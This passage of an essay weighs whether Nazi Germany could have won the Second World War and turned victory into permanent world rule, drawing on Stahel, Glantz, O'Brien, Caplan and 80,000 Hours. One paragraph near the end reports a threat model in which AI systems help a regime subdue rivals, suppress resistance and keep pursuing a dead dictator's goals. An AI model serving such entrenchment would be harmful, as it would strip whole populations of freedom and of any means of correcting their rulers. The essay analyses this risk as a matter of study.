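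David Stahel, in *Operation Barbarossa and Germany's Defeat in the East* (2009), argues almost the reverse, that the invasion had already failed by the middle of August. He uses the wartime records of the same two panzer groups and applies the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that an attack usually weakens as it advances, until the defence is stronger. The German plan depended on a small number of motorised divisions destroying the Red Army in one short campaign, and these divisions were wearing out before they had done so. Stahel also distrusts the post-war memoirs, in which the generals wanted to look far-sighted and to blame Hitler. His distrust bears on Stolfi's thesis, which is close to what Guderian and Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, claimed after the war.

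Stahel admits that the summer was a disaster for the Soviet Union, but argues in the book's conclusion that the country could bear its losses, that the Red Army was growing, and that it had only to survive until the German attack ran out of strength. Soviet mobilisation supports his argument. David Glantz's *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945* (2001) reports that the Red Army lost at least 2.8 million men by 1 October and another 1.6 million by the end of the year. In the same period it raised the equivalent of 821 divisions and lost 229. Soviet forces at the front grew from about 2.7 million in June 1941 to 5.3 million a year later, while Axis forces there remained at about 3.7 million. Halder wrote in his diary on 11 August 1941 that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360.

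Many of the new divisions had little training, and Germany could destroy them too. In *The World Will Hold Its Breath* (1999), a defence of Stolfi's thesis, R. D. Hooker says the Germans took 665,000 prisoners around Kiev and another 673,000 when they resumed the advance on Moscow in October. The Soviet Union kept fighting after both losses, so it is doubtful that one more encirclement in August would have defeated it, unless losing Moscow itself would have made the difference.

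The two sides also disagree about whether Germany could have supplied the attack. In a passage quoted in *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, an online forum discussion, Stolfi writes that Army Group Centre would have received about 24 supply trains a day in mid-August, up from 14 a month earlier, with railheads as far forward as Smolensk. Davie, in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, thinks that converting the Soviet railways to the German gauge was easier than German soldiers claimed.

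Martin van Creveld, a historian of military supply, nevertheless concluded in *Supplying War* (1977) that the army group could not have advanced on Moscow at the end of August. He thought Germany could have supplied at most 14 to 17 divisions for the attack, and doubted that they could have taken the city. Hooker replies that Germany supplied the move to Kiev and then an offensive towards Moscow in much worse weather. This is a reasonable objection, but most of the army group had spent weeks standing still and building up supplies before the October offensive. By early November the army group was getting about 16 trains a day, half the minimum it needed, and it stalled outside the city.

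If the Germans had taken Moscow, the Soviet Union would have lost its main railway junction and, by Hooker's figures, about a fifth of its heavy industry. Hooker thinks the regime might have collapsed as well. Yet in October Stalin moved most of his government to Kuibyshev, far to the east, which suggests he was preparing to fight on without the capital. A long advance would also have left the German flanks open. In *Guderian's Apologist*, a review of Stolfi's book, Eric Walters points out that the Soviet commanders Zhukov and Eremenko both thought reserves could have struck the Germans from the side. Stolfi used few Soviet sources and did not answer their argument in detail. Walters finds him convincing that Germany could have reached Moscow, but much less so that this would have won the war.

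Hitler also had reasons for his order. It gave priority to seizing the coal and industry of the Donets basin and cutting the Soviet Union off from its oil in the Caucasus, the kinds of resources that Tooze says Germany lacked. Glantz adds that fierce Soviet counterattacks around Smolensk helped to persuade Hitler to turn towards Kiev. His generals were begging for a different order, so one was certainly possible, and it might well have brought the Germans to Moscow. But victory would also have required Soviet resistance to collapse afterwards, and the evidence that it would have done so is much weaker.

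The German army was far from beaten that winter. Air Mail's *Retreat from Moscow* (2019), a review of a later book by Stahel, notes that by February 1942 the Soviet counter-offensive had recovered only 7 per cent of the territory Germany had taken. But Germany had needed to win in one campaign, and now it faced a long war. A newer general account, Mark Cartwright's *Operation Barbarossa* (2025), still attributes the Red Army's resilience to its larger reserves and better supply lines.

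### Air and sea power

Phillips Payson O'Brien doubts that the land war in the east decided the outcome. In *How the War Was Won* (2015), he estimates that Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States each put roughly two thirds or more of their arms production into aircraft, ships and the weapons used against them. In Germany, aircraft alone took about two fifths, while tanks and other armoured vehicles took less than a tenth. Even the tank battle at Kursk in July 1943 therefore destroyed only a small part of a year's German arms production.

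O'Brien argues that British and American air and sea power destroyed more than half of the Axis's equipment before it reached a battlefield. Bombing reduced the output of factories and fuel plants, and attacks on railways and shipping destroyed weapons on the way to the front. Fuel shortages also cut pilot training, so the Germans and Japanese lost many new aircraft in accidents or soon after entering combat.

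If O'Brien is right, a Soviet collapse would not have been enough for Germany to win the war, because it would still have faced the two powers doing the most damage to its war economy. But he measures losses of machines rather than men, and Glantz attributes about 80 per cent of the German armed forces' losses to the war in the east. Allied air power also did most of its damage from 1943 onwards, after the Red Army had survived its worst two years. With the Soviet Union gone, Germany could have moved men and factories to the air war, and an Allied landing in France would have been far more difficult. O'Brien's argument makes a German victory over the United States look very unlikely, but it does not show that the western Allies could have beaten Germany without the Soviet Union.

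American production was also harder to achieve than the totals suggest. Real output rose by 72 per cent between 1940 and 1945, according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*. But Alexander Field argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that American factories produced less per unit of labour and capital during the war. Firms had to switch suddenly to products they had never made. They hoarded scarce materials, and plants stood idle waiting for parts. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia cut off nearly all of America's supply of natural rubber, and replacing it with synthetic rubber took a large, hurried programme.

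Field's work weakens the claim that the United States could easily mobilize its industry, but it does not remove the American advantage in output. By Harrison's figures, the United States alone produced about $1,235 billion in goods and services in 1942, against $903 billion for all the Axis great powers, including occupied France. Even if American output had been a fifth lower, it would still have exceeded the Axis total.

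### Summer 1940 and December 1941

The structural case is much stronger for some dates than for others. Harrison's ratio of Allied to Axis output for 1940 is 2.1 to 1, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which were not fighting Germany that year, produced more than three quarters of the Allied output. In 1941 Britain produced about $344 billion, less than half of the $715 billion produced by Germany, Austria, Italy and occupied France. Adding the output of the British dominions and colonies, which was about $400 billion in 1938, would bring the two sides roughly level, but most of that output came from poor colonies and was hard to turn into weapons.

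These figures do not show that Germany could have crossed the Channel, but they do not show that Britain was sure to win either. Tooze's claim that Germany was too weak to beat Britain is more convincing as an argument against a successful invasion than against a negotiated peace. Citino's *The War Hitler Won* even treats the fighting of 1939–41 as a separate European war that Germany won.

By the end of December 1941, the Soviet Union had survived the first campaign and the United States was in the war. Glantz thinks the Soviet offensives that winter ensured that Germany could no longer win. Overy disagrees, and the CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* describes many people at the time wondering whether Germany could finish off the Soviet Union in the spring, before American strength arrived. But to win, Germany now had to defeat a Soviet Union that was already mobilised, and then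 somehow make the United States give up. In the summer of 1940, a different decision by the British War Cabinet might have been enough for Germany to win the war in the west.

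## Would a German victory have become lasting world rule?

If Britain had made peace in 1940 and the Soviet Union had collapsed a year or two later, Germany would have ruled Europe from the Atlantic to somewhere near the Urals. The Americas, most of Asia and most of Africa would still have been outside its control. Whether Germany would have tried to take them depends partly on Hitler's aims, which historians disagree about.

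### How far Hitler meant to go

In a lecture in Munich in November 1959, the British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper said he thought Hitler had wanted a land empire in the east, at the Soviet Union's expense, since the 1920s. *Hitler's War Aims Argued by Trevor-Roper* (Horiuchi, 2013) is about this lecture. *Nazi aggression* (Hogrefe, 2012) places Trevor-Roper among the historians who believe Hitler had a master plan for war, though the plan Trevor-Roper described was for ruling a continent rather than the world.

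Others think that conquering the continent was only one stage of Hitler's plans. In *Was World War II the Result of Hitler's Master Plan?*, the German historian Andreas Hillgruber and Kershaw disagree about how closely Hitler followed a programme. Hillgruber argues that Hitler wanted a European empire that could survive a blockade, and then African colonies and a strong Atlantic navy. Germany would have become one of four world powers, alongside the British Empire, Japan and the United States. Hitler expected the decisive struggle with America to come in the generation after his death. In his "Second Book" of 1928, he guessed that American power would not peak until around 1980.

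Hillgruber's evidence includes the fleet that Hitler ordered in January 1939, which was to have 10 capital ships, 4 aircraft carriers and 249 submarines by about 1945. Germany did not need such a fleet to conquer Ukraine, but it could have wanted one for a war with Britain alone.

Klaus Hildebrand argued in *The Foreign Policy of the Third Reich* (1973) that Hitler hoped to dominate the world in his own lifetime. According to HistoryNet, Gerhard Weinberg, who edited Hitler's "Second Book", thinks Hitler intended a series of wars, first against Britain and France, then the Soviet Union, then the United States and finally Japan. History News Network's *Hitler's Plan to Attack America* (1999) gives Weinberg's view that Hitler had assumed since the 1920s that Germany would fight America at some point. If so, not declaring war on the United States in 1941 would only have postponed the war.

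Hitler's remarks support more than one reading of his aims. The notes to Michaelis's *World Power Status or World Dominion?* (1972) collect several of them. In November 1937 Hitler said that expansion in Europe would meet Germany's need for space for one or two generations, and that later generations could deal with anything else. In July 1941, three weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, he told the Japanese ambassador that Germany and Japan should destroy the United States together. In October he told the Italian foreign minister that America was a problem for a later generation. Michaelis thinks Nazi Germany could not have coexisted with another world power in the long run, but he leaves open whether Hitler expected or wanted to fight America himself.

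The Goebbels diary entry that 80,000 Hours quotes as evidence of Hitler's ambition belongs with these remarks. Michaelis identifies the occasion as a talk to senior party officials in May 1943. Hitler had a strong motive to sound confident then, because the Axis was losing in North Africa, where its last troops surrendered within a week.

Hans Mommsen and Martin Broszat doubt that Hitler had a fixed plan. As Kershaw reports, Mommsen thought Nazi foreign policy was "expansion without object", driven by prestige and propaganda. Kershaw thinks that Hitler made the major decisions, and that outside pressures pushed him faster along a path he had already chosen. This dispute matters less for world rule than it first appears, because a regime that could not stop expanding would have come into conflict with America sooner or later, even without a plan.

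### America, the atomic bomb and Japan

Germany had no means of conquering the United States. It had been unable to cross the Channel, had built little of the large fleet it planned, and never finished an aircraft carrier. The Americans were also preparing to fight without a British base. In April 1941 their air force asked manufacturers for a bomber that could fly from North America to Europe and back. The result, the B-36, first flew in August 1946.

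The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. The Manhattan Project, which built them, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. The German army had given up control of its own nuclear project in 1942, after concluding that it would not produce a weapon in time to affect the war. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which a team in Chicago had managed in December 1942.

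A German victory in Europe might have delayed the American bomb beyond 1945 and led to a German one within several years of it. British research in 1941 helped persuade Washington that a bomb was feasible, and a Britain at peace with Germany might not have shared that research. Germany could have spent much more on nuclear research once it had stopped fighting in the east. With help from spies, the Soviet Union took four years to catch up with the United States. But Germany would have needed a long monopoly to rule the world through nuclear weapons, and the Americans did not conquer the world during theirs. A stand-off between two hostile nuclear powers would have been more likely.

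Even a complete Axis victory would have left two empires, because Japan had its own plans. Weinberg (2015), in *The World After the World War*, notes that Hitler and Mussolini expected large colonial empires in Africa, while Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, expected to control most of Asia as well as Australia and Alaska. In January 1942 the Axis powers divided their areas of operation at 70 degrees east, a line through western Siberia and what is now Pakistan. Germany could have gained influence abroad through threats or friendly dictators, but dictators with their own armies would have been harder to control than provincial governors.

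### Caplan on succession

A victorious Nazi regime would also have had to survive Hitler's death. According to Caplan's chapter in *Global catastrophic risks*, the key to a long-lived totalitarian regime is finding new leaders as committed as the old ones. The Soviet Union and China both failed at this. Khrushchev, who won the struggle to replace Stalin, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. As the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the party had trouble finding a reliable leader among them. In 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Gorbachev, who lost control of his own moderate reforms. After Mao died in 1976, China under Deng Xiaoping changed faster than the Soviet Union had.

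Caplan thinks these changes happened because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain totalitarian rule, not because economic failure forced them. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

He thinks the comparison with freer countries was the main reason they were unwilling, since senior officials were especially likely to see the difference for themselves. A regime can keep its future leaders from making this comparison by isolating the country, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But it then loses access to foreign ideas, falls behind, and may become so weak that its neighbours can remove it at little risk.

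A totalitarian world government could let its economy and science stagnate, because its leaders would have no better society to compare theirs with and no rival to keep up with. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only dangerous changes. He thinks a few totalitarian states sharing the world, as in George Orwell's *1984*, could also be quite stable, since all of them would be poor and miserable. A breakaway country that liberalised would endanger them.

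China is a difficult case for this theory. Mao's China had little contact with the West, yet it changed course sooner after its dictator's death than the Soviet Union did. Leaders can also tire of terror because it threatens them personally. Mao had purged Deng twice, and Stalin's heirs had spent years wondering who would be arrested next. Leaders of a world government would have no foreign countries to compare their own with, but they would still have this reason to fear terror.

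### Germany after Hitler

With the United States and Japan undefeated, a German empire would have faced Caplan's dilemma in full. Nazi Germany also had no reliable way to choose a new leader. On 1 September 1939 Hitler named Hermann Göring as his successor and Rudolf Hess as next in line. After them, a senate was supposed to choose the leader, but Hitler never created one. Hess flew to Scotland in May 1941 and spent the rest of the war in British custody.

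Kershaw calls Göring "the second man in the Reich" and says he made a late attempt to delay war in 1939. He might therefore have been a more cautious ruler abroad, though he had pushed for the takeover of Austria in 1938. He was no liberal, and in July 1941 he signed the order telling Reinhard Heydrich to prepare a "final solution of the Jewish question".

Göring would also have had rivals. Heinrich Himmler controlled the police and the SS, which had its own army. Martin Bormann ran the party organization and controlled access to Hitler, and the generals commanded the regular army. In April 1945 Göring asked whether he should take over, and Hitler dismissed him. Himmler offered to negotiate with the western Allies, and Hitler expelled him from the party. Hitler's will then divided his offices, making Admiral Karl Dönitz president and Joseph Goebbels chancellor.

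Those quarrels took place in a collapsing state, so they are weak evidence about an orderly handover in, say, 1955. Stalin's heirs fought too, and had Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, shot within a year of Stalin's death, but the Soviet Union lasted until 1991. A Nazi succession struggle might also have changed the regime without destroying it. But if the winner had eased the terror and given up trying to remake society, Germany would have become an ordinary dictatorship, and totalitarian rule would have ended even though the regime survived.

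Mommsen and Broszat thought the regime was less likely to last. By Kershaw's account, both thought it depended on constant action to hold together. Mommsen believed this took it ever further from political stability, and Broszat believed it was bound to end in "self-destructive madness". If they were right, a victorious regime would have had to find new enemies or collapse. But their view may owe something to hindsight, since the regime did destroy itself. Victory would have given Hitler enormous prestige, and by the 1960s many of his officials would have grown up in the Hitler Youth.

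The empire would have been hard to hold. SS planners drafted a General Plan East, under which Germany would expel, starve or kill tens of millions of people in eastern Europe and replace them with German settlers over about 25 to 30 years. The plan would have needed millions of settlers, whom Germany would have struggled to find, and a large permanent garrison in regions that had yielded little even during the war. Caplan points out that the Nazis committed most of their atrocities against people in occupied countries, whereas the Soviets committed most of theirs against Soviet citizens. Germany would have had to hold down many nations that had recently governed themselves. Their revolts might all have failed, but a later leader could have decided that holding all of these nations was not worth the effort.

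### Other regimes and new technology

80,000 Hours attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to some combination of outside rivals, internal resistance and the succession problem. Foreign armies brought down Nazi Germany after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia after 4. Soviet rule lasted 74 years, from 1917 to 1991, though 80,000 Hours gives 79. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and none of these regimes has lasted a century.

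If a regime had the same 1 in 74 chance of falling every year, it would last 74 years on average, and its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about one in 800,000. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent, roughly a twentieth of that rate. Caplan argues that a world government might do this because it would have no foreign rivals. But no such government has ever existed, so the historical record cannot show how large the reduction would be.

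Writers who worry about the future expect technology to supply what the Nazis lacked. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could weaken all three forces. A state with much better AI than its rivals might subdue them with threats alone. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could put down resistance at home without soldiers who might disobey. Copies and error correction could keep an AI system pursuing a dictator's goals after his death.

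Caplan worries less about surveillance, because the Soviet Union after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thinks the real threat to such a regime is secret sceptics in the ruling party, so he worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep them out, and about longer lives for dictators. He also acknowledges the objection that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain to organise.

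The Nazis had none of these technologies, but a Nazi world government would only have had to last until somebody invented them. At a yearly risk of 1 in 74, a regime in power in 1945 would have had about a one-in-three chance of surviving to 2025. This is the best argument that Nazi rule could have become permanent, but it conflicts with Caplan's expectation that a totalitarian world would stagnate. Without free countries to do the research, the technology might have come much later, or never.

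### The published estimates

Caplan's figures in *Global catastrophic risks* are for a totalitarian world government that emerges within the next thousand years and lasts at least a thousand years.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
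| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

The number of countries makes by far the largest difference, a factor of 250. Caplan calls the exercise guesswork, and in a 2008 post on Econlib he said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

80,000 Hours roughly estimates that, over about the next century, there is a 25 per cent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 per cent chance that somebody tries to use it that way, and a 5 per cent chance that they succeed. Multiplied together, these give about a 0.3 per cent chance of permanent rule, or roughly 1 in 320.

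80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) cites estimates of the risk as high as 5 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent covers ten centuries, or about 0.5 per cent per century if spread evenly, so it is closer to 80,000 Hours' own estimate than it looks. The two still measure different things, because 80,000 Hours means a much longer-lasting regime but also counts one that rules only a single large country.

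David Althaus, who researches the risks from malevolent leaders, criticised an earlier version of the 80,000 Hours profile, which put the risk at about 1 in 30,000 by multiplying 10, 3 and 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours had argued that other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus replied that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did. He agreed that one regime was very unlikely to control the whole future, but thought the chance that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a significant part of it might be above 1 per cent. 80,000 Hours says it updated the article in response to feedback. Its current estimate is about a hundred times higher than the one Althaus criticised, which suggests that these figures are little more than structured guesses.

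The example of the Axis only partly supports Althaus's argument. Its members fought the same enemies, but Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union two months before the German invasion and kept to it until August 1945. If Weinberg is right, Hitler meant to fight Japan eventually. This sort of cooperation could help several dictatorships survive side by side, but it would not have given Germany world rule.

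### Multiplying the steps

The figures below are illustrative. The first row gives Germany a 30 per cent chance of victory in Europe, a 5 per cent chance of world rule if it won, and a 5 per cent chance of making that rule permanent. The other rows change one or two of these figures.

| Case | Victory in Europe | World rule, given victory | Permanence, given both | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
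| Starting figures | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0.075% |
| Victory unlikely | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Victory more likely than not | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.15% |
| Victory certain | 100% | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |
| World rule easier | 30% | 25% | 5% | 0.375% |
| Permanence easier | 30% | 5% | 25% | 0.375% |
| Both easier | 30% | 25% | 25% | 1.9% |

One person could put Germany's chance of winning in Europe at 60 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and both could still put the chance of permanent Nazi world rule below 1 in 600. Even if Germany had been certain to win in Europe, that chance could not have exceeded 1 in 400. Raising either of the later chances to 25 per cent increases it more than making victory certain does.

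The chance of each step also depends on how the earlier ones went. A Germany that had made peace with Britain in 1940 and then quickly beaten the Soviet Union would have had a better chance of going further than one that had fought to an exhausted stalemate in 1946. The 5 per cent for world rule is therefore an average over very different victories. The easiest ones would have made world rule most likely, but they also required the most luck.
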